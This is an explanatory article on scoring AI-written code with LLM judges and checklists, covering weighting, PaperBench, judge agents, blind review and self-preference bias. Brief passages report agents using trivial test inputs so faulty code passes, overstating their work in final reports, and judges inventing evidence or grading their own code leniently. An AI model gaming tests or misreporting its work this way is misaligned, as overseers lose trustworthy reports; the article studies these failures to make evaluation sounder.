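# Scoring AI-generated code against a checklist with an LLM judge: blind review, scoring variance, and why completeness is not correctness

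## What an LLM judge and a checklist are

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade work such as an essay, a summary or a computer program. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between rating something against stated criteria, with a number or a yes or no, and ranking several candidates. A checklist is one way of stating the criteria. Somebody splits the task into short statements, called *checklist items*, such as "the program reads a CSV file". The judge marks each item as met or not met, and its decision on one item is a *verdict*. The program's *completeness score* is the share of items marked as met, with or without extra weight for the important ones.

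The use of LLM judges in software engineering research is recent and has spread fast. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, found 42 studies that used them: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025, up to early August. In 27 of the 42, the judge graded generated code. Researchers use LLM judges largely to save the time, money and specialised knowledge that human evaluation takes. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly for those reasons. The count of papers excludes private use by companies, but several coding benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) released in 2026 also rely on an LLM judge. The reliability of these judges is less settled. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews much of the same literature and calls the method promising but fragile, because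 the choice of model, task format and prompt design can all change the judge's decision.

### Submissions, specifications and tests

A coding agent is an LLM with tools for opening files, changing them and running commands. In the benchmark *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), the agent reads a bug description, searches the project's files, edits the code, runs any available commands or tests, and hands in a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Other agents write a whole program from scratch. A *submission* is the program or code change that someone wants graded.

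A specification is a statement of what the program should do. It can be a formal document, but it is often a paragraph in a bug tracker or a message from a client. A submission has *functional correctness* if it gives the results its specification requires for every input the specification covers. Real specifications omit details, which makes this definition harder to apply. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. In every task, the client's first request omits something the software needs. In one made-up example, the request omits which cancellations qualify for a refund. The coding agent has to ask a simulated client for the missing details before it starts writing code.

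The usual way to grade code is to test it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This gives direct evidence of what the program does on those inputs, and a machine can repeat it thousands of times without anyone reading the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the bug. The other set passes both before and after the fix, and is there to check that the submission hasn't broken anything else in the project. A submission succeeds only if it passes every test, and the agent sees none of them while it works. Executable tests that the producer of the code never saw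 are called *hidden tests*. Hiding them keeps an agent from writing code that fits the tests and little else.

### The expense splitter

Suppose some friends come back from a trip and want to settle up. They ask a coding agent for a command-line program, one that people start by typing a command, which takes a file of expenses and works out who owes what. Each row of the file has the name of the person who paid, the amount, the currency and the names of those who took part. The checklist for the program has ten items:

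1. It reads a CSV file (a table in plain text).
2. It rejects rows without an amount.
3. It handles several currencies.
4. It computes each person's share.
5. It prints who pays whom.
6. It rounds to cents.
7. It offers JSON output (a text format that other programs can read).
8. It saves history.
9. It has help text.
10. It has tests.

The agent delivers a tidy program with code for all ten. The fault is in the lines that work out a share:

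```python
payers = {row["paid_by"] for row in rows}
share = row["amount"] / len(payers)
```

The first line collects the names of everyone who paid for anything in the file. The second divides the bill by the number of those names, when it should divide by the number of people who took part. If the file has a single row, for a 90-euro dinner that Ana paid for and shared with Ben and Chloe, the program counts one payer, divides 90 by 1, and charges each of the three 90 euros instead of 30. Ben and Chloe would then pay Ana a total of 180 euros for the 90-euro dinner.

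In a fuller file, Ana pays 90 euros for dinner, Ben pays 30 for a taxi, Chloe pays 60 for museum tickets, and all three share everything. Three people paid and three took part, so the division is correct. Each person's share is 60 euros, so Ben gives Ana 30 and Chloe is even. Anyone who tries the splitter on a file like this gets the correct answer and has no reason to look further.

The splitter's own tests use a file of this fuller kind, and they pass. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) includes this mistake in its list of 28 behaviours to look for in coding agents. It calls the mistake "trivial test inputs", meaning that the agent used only inputs on which subtly wrong code also passes. Weak tests like these are a general problem. For *TestSuiteBench* (2026), researchers had agents write tests for 165 open-source applications, then ran the tests on altered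 versions of the programs, each of which broke a single requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the broken versions. Many of the test suites were too small and missed the input combinations that would have exposed the fault.

### Where tests run out

Testing the splitter on Ana's dinner would expose its fault immediately, but somebody has to write that test, and the program has to run.

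Old software may no longer run, even if its own code hasn't changed, because the outside packages, installers and download addresses it depends on can disappear. *RELAY* (Nourry and Higo, 2026) examined 14,159 historical cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for crashes in open-source software. All of them had once built and run, but attempts to rebuild the software and reproduce the recorded crash failed in 9,868 cases (69.7%). Reusable fixes and repair agents together restored 37 to 39 of a sample of 50 failures, though these repairs add work before grading can start. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports a higher success rate for old Android packages, 83.7% (15,831 of 18,904). Its sample included only packages that had once been reproducible bit for bit, which are presumably better maintained than most.

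Whole applications are hard to test for a different reason. A test script has to know what to type or where to click. One agent's splitter might start with `split trip.csv` and another's with `settle --file trip.csv`. A script for the first fails on the second, though both programs may work. Li and colleagues avoid this by specifying in advance how to start the software, what goes in and what comes out. That is harder when the whole design is open. In *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents explored real websites and Android apps through the screen alone and then rebuilt them, with layout and wording left free. The benchmark covers 54 applications and 1,446 hidden requirements. A judge operates each replica with pointer and keyboard and checks whether each required task can be completed, so there is no need to write a separate script for every replica.

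Some requirements concern the structure of the code, and then two programs can behave identically while only one complies. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the company Cognition, give an example from a C++ project. The task is to send every warning message through one new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For a message of several lines, the project's maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through it and wrote the rest straight to the error output. On the screen the two versions look the same. If someone later changes where the function writes, the second version will scatter its messages over two places. A test of today's output cannot tell them apart. Lu and colleagues therefore keep ordinary tests for whatever a machine can check exactly, and prefer an LLM for questions of idiom, readability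 and design. (Cognition's leaderboard has since moved on to a version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.)

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) suggests that maintainers care a good deal about such things. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to code that did not fix the bug. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The newest agent in the study dates from 2025, so the share may well be different now.

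Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had already screened for quality, and found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of one particular solution. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the rate of flawed tasks among all 500 is probably much lower. METR's maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only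 one of those tasks.

### Four ways to grade a program

Where tests are missing or unsuitable, people used to measure how closely a submission resembled a known solution, which penalises good programs written differently. An LLM judge can grade code without a known solution, and there are three main ways to use one.

| Way of grading | What it needs | What comes out for the splitter | What stays open |
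|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Test files and a machine on which the program runs | A pass or fail for each test | Behaviour on inputs outside the tests |
| One overall score | The specification and the code | A single number, such as 8 out of 10 | Which parts fell short |
| Ranking | The specification and at least two rival splitters | An order, best to worst | Whether even the best one works |
| Checklist | A list of items and the submission | Ten verdicts and the share of items met | Anything that no item covers, and any wrong verdict |

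An overall score is the simplest to get because it takes only one question to the model, but nobody can see where the number came from. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) add in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that a judge given only the task description and the changed lines cannot inspect the rest of the project. Ranking suits a developer who has several attempts and needs to choose one. Ranking is pairwise when the judge compares two submissions and list-wise when the judge orders more than two (He and colleagues). A checklist takes more effort up front, but a developer can check its individual verdicts. If the judge marks "saves history" as not met, the developer can open the code and look. A high score still does not guarantee that the submission passes its tests, as Gerek and colleagues stress, because code can have the required parts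 and still behave incorrectly.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods. The model Qwen3-Coder made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, each method picked one attempt per task, and the benchmark's hidden tests then checked the pick. Picking at random solved 39.6% of the tasks, and picking perfectly would have solved 65.6%. Picking with tests written by another agent solved 49.0%, a judge that gave each attempt one overall score reached 50.2%, and the checklist reached 54.2%. An agent had written the checklist after exploring the project's files, so its items could name the functions and conventions that mattered there. Its four-point lead over the single-score judge is useful but not huge, and it comes from a fairly small model's attempts. The experiment also mixes two of the methods,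 since it used checklist scores to rank the attempts.

This method is appealing partly because it is cheap. Gerek and colleagues, who built on it, paid a median of 25 cents for an agent to write a checklist and half a cent to judge one submission against it, at August and September 2026 prices. They did not have to run the code.

### Kinds of review and kinds of error

The simplest LLM judge reads its prompt and answers. A *judge agent* can also open files, search and run commands. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, the judge agent inspects the finished files or the state of an application and grades one item per turn.

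Reviews differ in what the judge sees. In a *static review*, the judge reads the code without running it. In a *black-box review*, it grades the program's behaviour without seeing the source code, as when Xu and colleagues' judge clicks through a rebuilt app. Either kind can also be a *blind review*, in which the judge does not know who or what produced the submission.

A *false pass* is a verdict of "met" on an item that the submission does not meet, such as a tick beside "saves history" for a splitter that writes nothing to disk. A *false fail* is a verdict of "not met" on an item that the submission does meet, perhaps because the help text is in a file the judge never opened. These errors are less likely on some items than on others. An *objective item* is one whose verdict follows from evidence that any competent reviewer would read the same way. "Offers JSON output" comes close, since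 a reviewer can request the output and check that it is valid JSON. A *borderline item* is one on which the same judge gives different verdicts when asked again about the same code. "Handles several currencies" could easily be borderline if a program accepts dollars and euros but never converts between them.

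## How a judge turns a program into a checklist score

Producing a checklist score takes six steps. Someone derives checklist items from the specification and finalizes the list. The judge then finds the relevant files, collects evidence and gives a verdict on each item, and a short calculation turns the verdicts into a number. Only the calculation is exact. Mistakes in the earlier steps carry through to the score and often can't be detected from it.

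### Writing the checklist

A person who knows the task well can write the items by hand, but this is slow. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. They wrote each checklist with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks. They also tried using models to write the checklists, but models such as OpenAI's o1 were good at summarising the papers and struggled to produce a reliable checklist from start to finish.

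More recent projects rely on models anyway. Gerek and colleagues give an agent the project as it stood before the change, without its version history, so that the agent cannot look up the real solution. The agent learns only how many lines, *L*, the real solution added or removed, and this sets the approximate number of items, *N*:

*N* = min(60, round(8 + *L*/12))

A 48-line fix gets about 12 items. The agent also has instructions to write only items that any correct solution could satisfy, because otherwise submissions would score higher for resembling one particular solution. The instructions don't fully work, since among submissions that pass the tests, the ones closest to the known solution still score higher.

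In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) study whether coding agents obey instructions such as a project's house rules. An agent sees some of those rules only when it uses a certain tool, so they ran a reference agent 16 times on each task, had a model propose checklist items from every run, and merged the results into one list. People then audited a sample and found more than 95% of the items objective.

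Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. A model drafted a checklist for each of 50 bugs, and developers corrected 44 of the drafts. Some drafts contained factual errors, and others demanded details of the known fix, which the model had seen. Most edits were modest, with a median of 276 characters in drafts of about 2,000.

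The same researchers also measured how much the checklist matters to human graders. Three graders judged 52 bug fixes, at first using their own checklists. Agreement between each pair, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.19 and 0.39. It rose to between 0.53 and 0.84 when both graders used the same checklist. Much of the disagreement between graders is therefore about what to check for in the code.

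A bad checklist can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no checklist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment on JudgeBench, a test for LLM judges, in which carelessly generated checklists lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written checklists with human-written ones raised accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 hard comparisons. Those judges were choosing between two answers, so the figures may not carry over to verdicts on single items.

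Gerek and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in a score. *Item-sampling error* comes from the list, which may omit a requirement or include one that doesn't belong. *Rating error* comes from the judge's verdicts. As an example of the first, suppose the friends wanted the program to subtract refunds from the bill, but it crashes when Ana enters a returned hotel deposit as a negative amount. None of the ten items on the splitter's checklist covers refunds, so even a flawless judge would take nothing off for the crash.

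### Fixing the list before grading

A judge that writes checklist items while reading the splitter will probably just describe the splitter. "Divides each amount by the number of payers" accurately describes the code, so the code meets it perfectly. Gerek and colleagues therefore finish the checklist before the judge sees any submission. In *RECLAIM*, a benchmark in which agents reproduce results from 100 papers, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) go a little further by fixing the exact result to reproduce and the tolerance before any agent starts. They also froze the scoring rules before grading began.

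Some designs also hide all or part of the checklist. Starace and colleagues hide it from the agent, which could otherwise write code to fit the list. Gerek and colleagues hide the weights from the judge so that an item's importance cannot influence the verdict.

Any mistake in a fixed checklist affects every submission graded on it. The score also depends on which checklist is used. Two agents that write checklists for the same task may pick different requirements, so a 0.8 on one and a 0.7 on the other do not show which program is better. Gerek and colleagues compare raw scores only between submissions graded on the same checklist.

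### From files to verdicts

The splitter is short enough to fit into a prompt whole, but in a large project the judge must first find the code relevant to the item. The PaperBench judge gets a list of all file names, ranks them by relevance to the item, and reads at most the top ten if the whole project does not fit. If the relevant function is in the eleventh file, the judge will probably fail the item wrongly. Gerek and colleagues leave the searching to the agent that writes the items. Their judge sees only the task description, the changed lines and the items, so it cannot investigate a suspected problem in a file that the submission did not change.

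A judge also needs rules for what counts as evidence, because a README file may describe JSON output when the function behind it is an empty placeholder. *SA-Bench* (2026) prompts its judge to rely mainly on code and configuration, to use documentation only as support, and to keep scores low where it finds mostly placeholders. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims. The judge traces every number back to the run that produced it, and can write small scripts to recompute results from saved files. If the agent copied a number from the paper, the whole run scores zero.

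The judge should cite the file and line that support its verdict. A person can then check the verdict in seconds, and a judge that found nothing has a harder time marking the item as met. But the verdict can be wrong even when the citation is accurate. For "computes each person's share", the judge can cite the line that divides by `len(payers)`. That line is in the cited file and computes a share, but the amount is wrong.

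### Adding up

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the judge marks item *i* as met and 0 if not, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of the item. The completeness score is the weighted mean:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose a judge notices the splitter's faulty division and marks item 4 as not met and the other nine as met. The score then depends on the weights:

| Weights | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every item | 9/10 | 0.90 |
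| 3 for items 1, 4 and 5; 2 for items 2, 3 and 6; 1 for the rest | 16/19 | 0.84 |
| 10 for item 4; 1 for the rest | 9/19 | 0.47 |

The code is the same in all three rows. The second row uses the scale of Gerek and colleagues, where 3 is a must-have, 2 is important and 1 is nice to have. A program for splitting expenses that splits them wrongly arguably deserves less than half marks, so the third row's weights are reasonable even though they may look extreme. But if the judge misses the fault, the score is 1.00 whatever the weights.

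A score of 0.84 is an estimate that the program meets 84% of the listed requirements, weighted by importance. Gerek and colleagues point out that it is not the probability of passing the tests or the percentage of the work that is finished.

Long checklists are often organized as a tree. The main requirement is at the top, each branch divides it into smaller ones, and the judge grades only the *leaves*, the items at the ends. Each branch's score is the weighted mean of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the program's score. The splitter's items could form three branches: reading the file (items 1 to 3), working out the debts (4 to 6) and extras (7 to 10). With equal weights throughout, the debts branch scores 2/3 and the program scores (1 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 0.89. If the debts branch counts three times as much as each of the others, the program scores (1 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/5,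 or 0.80.

In a tree, a branch's weight does not depend on how many items it contains. Suppose someone adds ten more trivial extras to the list and the splitter meets them all. On a flat list with equal weights, its score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but in the tree with three equal branches it stays at 0.89. The difference matters for real checklists such as one in PaperBench, where 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves check whether some step ran and only 22 check whether the results match.

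A judge can also give credit only when a program meets every item, in which case the splitter would score zero. Ding and colleagues report scores with and without partial credit for eight models. On average the models met 80 to 86% of the items in a task, but they met every item in only 10 to 28% of tasks. Ding and colleagues also leave out items whose condition never arose, such as a rule about a tool that the agent didn't use. This is fair to the agent, but an agent could raise its score by avoiding situations in which a rule applies.

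### PaperBench

OpenAI's PaperBench is the most detailed published example of tree scoring for code. An agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, then submits code with a script that should rerun the experiments. Starace and colleagues run the script on a fresh machine, which separates real results from numbers the agent typed into a file. The 20 checklists have 8,316 leaves in total. Their writers kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could probably check each one in under 15 minutes.

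The judge is given different files for each of the three kinds of leaf, but it always gets the documentation and the script.

| Kind of leaf | What it asks | What else the judge sees | A similar item for the splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code contain a correct implementation? | Source code | The code divides each bill by the number of people who took part |
| Execution | Did this step run? | Source code and the log of the run | The program processed the whole trip file |
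| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper? | The log and the output files, without the source code | The output says that Ben owes Ana 30 euros |

The judge grades one leaf at a time. It first writes down what a correct solution should look like, then compares the files with that description. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand, leaf by leaf, and compared the judge's verdicts with their own.

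They report the judge's agreement with the human graders mainly as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the judge passed that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of items the human graders passed that the judge also passed. If the graders pass 50 items, and the judge passes 60 that include 45 of those 50, precision is 45/60 = 0.75 and recall is 45/50 = 0.90. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.82. It is low if either measure is low, so a judge cannot get a good F1 by passing everything or almost nothing.

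With the model o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. Its accuracy was also 0.83, so about one verdict in six differed from the human one. F1 varied by kind of leaf. It was 0.94 for matching results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code development. The judge was therefore weakest at reading code and deciding whether it is right, which is all that a static review does. With the larger model o1, F1 on code development was 0.74, but grading cost $830 per submission instead of $66.

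These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well read code better. Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026 and measured an F1 of 0.82 against human graders. But that figure is for one verdict on each whole run, so it doesn't show whether judges have improved on single items.

A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the run and grades only the leaves for code development, at about $10 per submission. With the same agent setup, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark score was lower because o1 scored 43.3% on code development but only 4.5% on execution and 0.0% on results.

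That doesn't prove the code was wrong. An agent can write a correct function and then fail to call it from the script. The scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that many agents never set up the full experiments. Machine learning researchers who had a doctorate or were working towards one had a similar problem. Their best attempts at three of the papers scored 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results. Some of the gap may also come from false passes, because the judge was much weaker at grading code.

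For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of performance on the full benchmark. Code-Dev remains popular, presumably because it is cheap. *DeepCode* (2025) and *ReproAgent* (2026) both use it to measure their agents. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is stricter. It deletes all generated output after the agent finishes, reruns the code, and accepts only evidence from the rerun.

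### Agent-as-a-Judge

A fixed routine gives the PaperBench judge its files. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2024) had already tried giving the judge tools to explore the project. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks, each to build a small AI application, with 365 requirements in total. The coding agents MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands attempted every task.

The requirements depend on one another. For example, a program that recognises emotions in speech cannot save a meaningful accuracy figure until it has a working model. Another way to score the same verdicts is to count a requirement only if it and everything it depends on are met. GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements when each counted separately, but 29.0% under this rule. In the splitter, printing who pays whom and rounding to cents both depend on the shares. Because the division is faulty, those two items no longer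 count, and the score with equal weights falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

Zhuge and colleagues tested each judge in two settings, one with only the finished files and one that added a log of the coding agent's steps. They call the first setting "black-box", but it is not a black-box review in the sense used here because the judge can read the source code. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus of three human evaluators. The last column, calculated from the human verdicts, shows how often a judge that always answers "not met" would agree with that consensus.

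| Coding agent | Plain LLM judge, files only | Judge agent, files only | Plain LLM judge, with log | Judge agent, with log | Always "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 68.9% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 86.6% | 55.2% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 70.8% | 90.2% | 57.1% |

The plain judge looks rather poor against the last column. MetaGPT met so few requirements that marking every one as unmet would come close to the plain judge's 84.2%. For OpenHands, the plain judge with files only was barely better than marking everything as unmet. The judge agent did much better in both settings and agreed with the consensus about as often as a single human evaluator, who did so 85 to 89% of the time on average.

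Much of the improvement came from finding the right files. On OpenHands' work, a judge with no tools reached 65% agreement. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76%, letting the judge read files raised it to 82%, and adding a tool that locates the files relevant to a requirement raised it to 90%. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake could lead to others. That is a good reason to judge each item afresh, even if it means rereading the same files. The programs in this test had only a few hundred lines, so finding the right files may be harder in larger projects.

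The human consensus took 86.5 hours of work. Before discussing their verdicts, pairs of evaluators disagreed on about 10 to 30% of the requirements. In their notes, two of the three evaluators describe grading without running the code. The 90% agreement therefore shows that the judge agent reads code about as well as these people did, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the programs worked.

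### The Hearsay audit

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) study whether an outsider can check the logs that coding agents leave behind. As part of the study, they audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) for ten properties, including a log that an outsider can verify without trusting the framework. Claude Sonnet 5 marked each property as present, partial or absent, giving 160 verdicts. The study did not grade submissions, but its unusually strict procedure would suit the splitter's ten items just as well.

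First, a separate pass reads the project and writes a *location index*, which lists only the paths and search terms where each property would be if it existed. Dai and colleagues reject an index that contains evaluative language or counts of lines and files. The index shows the scorer where to look without giving it an opinion of what is there. The first index left out all the places where tests and configuration checks are kept, so a further pass wrote a second index for those.

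The scorer gets one property at a time, with definitions of the three verdicts. It is not given the other properties, the claim the study is testing or the expected answer. This keeps it from favoring the expected result, and keeps a good impression on one property from affecting the verdict on the next. Each piece of evidence must include a file, a range of lines and a short quotation. For a verdict of "absent", the evidence is what the scorer found where the property should have been.

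A script then discards any score that doesn't cite a real file and line. This check is worth doing because models sometimes invent evidence. In another experiment in the same study, three models had to quote passages from agents' logs to support their answers, and the quoted passage did not exist for 4%, 7% and 15% of the citations. The script catches invented references, but it cannot check whether a real line supports the verdict.

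The judge scores each property three times, and the majority verdict counts. All three passes agreed on 128 of the 160 verdicts. Voting corrects the judge's occasional errors, but not mistakes it makes every time.

Finally, a different model, Claude Opus, reviews every item marked absent, since the scorer may not have opened the right file. It reviewed 77 such verdicts, including some on older versions of the frameworks, and named files worth rechecking for 46 of them. Each of those 46 verdicts then got three fresh passes, and five changed.

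Two people also regraded 33 of the verdicts without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 26 (79%). That was one verdict short of the 80% minimum Dai and colleagues had set in advance, so they base no conclusions on the properties in that sample. Their main finding is that none of the 16 frameworks keeps a log that an outsider can verify. That property was not in the human sample, but a DeepSeek model regraded all 160 verdicts and also found no such log.

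A second model rechecks only the items marked absent. This makes sense for Dai and colleagues, because a single overlooked log would overturn their main finding. For someone grading the splitter, a false pass is the bigger risk. If the scorer marks "computes each person's share" as present and cites the faulty division, the cited code does exist, the other two scoring runs may well agree, and no second model rechecks the verdict.

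## What a blind review withholds and what it protects against

"Withholding the source" from a judge can mean hiding the author, as in a blind review, or hiding the code, as in a black-box review. The two methods prevent different errors, and an evaluator can use both.

A blind review prevents scoring errors caused by information about the author. If the prompt names a highly rated model as the author of the splitter, the judge may accept the line that divides by `len(payers)` without checking it closely. If the prompt attributes the code to a beginner, the judge may fail "handles several currencies" over a detail it would otherwise have accepted.

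A black-box review prevents errors that come from the look of the code. The judge can't give credit for a tidy layout, a reassuring comment or a function with the right name, because it doesn't see the code. But it will fail the code on item 4 if it runs the splitter only on Ana's dinner, and pass it if it runs only the fuller file. It also can't grade item 10, "has tests". And the review isn't automatically blind, since the program's help text may name the agent that wrote it.

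### What else to withhold

A judge that is told what the researchers hope to find may favour it, which is why Dai and colleagues kept their claim from the scorer. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) applies the same precaution to generated code. It compares models that write a finished file in one go with models that work through a series of edits. Its judge, GPT-4.1, receives the task, the original file and one finished file, but isn't told which model or method produced the file or whether it passed an automatic check. The researchers wanted to know whether that check missed differences in quality, and a judge given the result might simply have repeated it.

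Other scores can also influence a judge. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), a study outside programming, LLM judges scored models' written answers about short clips. An audit found that the judges' prompt included the average score people had received on each clip. This raised the judges' scores and made the comparison between models and people partly circular, so the researchers had the same answers scored again without the averages. Likewise, the prompt for grading the splitter should not mention that a rival program got nine out of ten.

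The producer's own account of its work is harder to withhold because the judge needs to see documentation to score some items. This account includes the README file, code comments, any progress notes and the agent's final message. It can be wrong. If it says "All features work and all tests pass" about the splitter, only the second half is true. One solution is to keep the help text for item 9 and remove the comments before the judge reads the code for item 4.

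A judge sometimes needs to see the full record of an agent's work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges classify what went wrong when agents wrote engineering simulations, so they see each agent's messages and actions. They are told to distinguish the tests an agent planned from the checks it ran. Another model then reviews the judges' labels and reasons, with anonymous identifiers in place of the judges' names. It is told not to take a majority vote or defer to any one judge.

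### How evaluators hide the author

infina-pfa's *AI Coding Tool Benchmark*, from 2026, compares nine setups of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Eight have add-ons such as plugins and packs of instructions, and one has none. All nine use the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and carry out the same three tasks in the same project. Judges from three model families then grade the code changes against a 20-item checklist.

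Each submission gets a neutral label from the NATO alphabet, such as Alpha or Bravo. According to the project's *Verification Guide*, the key that matches labels to setups is in a separate file with "mapping-DO-NOT-OPEN" in its name. A script removes the folders with telltale names that the add-ons leave behind, such as `.claudekit`, and deletes plugin versions and collection times from the file of automatic measurements. The project describes this blinding as "structural, not semantic", because a skilled judge could still recognise a setup by its coding style.

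All nine setups use a Claude model, so a judge that favours Claude's code should favour them about equally. The ranking is therefore fairly safe from that bias even if the blinding fails. A comparison between Claude and GPT would not have this protection.

Judge agents need more thorough blinding because they can explore files. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific requests, judges opened an average of four output files per assessment. The researchers replaced folder names with codes and removed the names of models and companies from the agents' text. They also withheld the cost per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, because the price can identify the company. For the splitter, removing the version history would also be sensible, as it may list the coding agent as an author.

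When a judge sees several submissions together, their order can also affect the result. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the answers separately for each judge and, where possible, removes formatting typical of a particular model. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) repeats the grading with only the names hidden, with only the order shuffled, and with both changes, to separate the effect of names from that of order.

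None of these steps changes the style of the code, and style can identify the model quite reliably. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), classifiers trained for the purpose identified the right model out of 20 nearly 90% of the time. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) does similar work on C programs from eight models. A judge has no such training and is doing a different task, so it may not identify the model, but removing the name from a file doesn't guarantee that it can't.

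### What a label does

Human reviewers respond to information about the author too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Labels giving the author's seniority affected how effective they thought the code was, but labels disclosing AI use did not. Earlier studies had found a penalty for AI use, and the difference may be because these engineers worked where it was normal. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of 32 reviewers looked for different problems when the code was labeled as written by an LLM. Those who trusted AI more expected quality and consistency problems, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic.

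In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how authorship labels affect the ratings of ten LLM judges, using story elements rather than code. Each model chose sets of elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so that no set carried its author's writing style. The judges rated the sets on scales from 1 to 7. A set's average rating was about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model". All ten judges showed this effect, and the true author made no difference.

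Naming a particular model lets its reputation affect the score. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with blog posts in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the post. Hiding the label prevents both effects and takes almost no effort.

### Self-preference without a label

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to grade its own work too generously, and *same-family bias* is its tendency to do the same for related models. Both can occur in a blind review. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured both biases in checklist scoring, using programs that 12 models wrote for the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They turned each of 5,685 hidden tests into a checklist item, and the judge had to decide whether the program would pass it. They knew the correct verdicts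 from running the tests. The prompts did not say which model wrote the program.

For each judge they calculated a ratio:

*R* = false-pass rate on the judge's own code / average false-pass rate on code from unrelated models

The false-pass rate is the share of failed tests that the judge marks as passed. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of the failures in its own code and 2% of those in other models' code, *R* is 3. If the two rates are equal, *R* is 1.

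*R* was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. Two of the 12 judges had ratios below 1. GPT-5 was correct in 97% of its verdicts, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and even a modest rate of passing its own would give a high ratio. Strong models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were similarly hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones.

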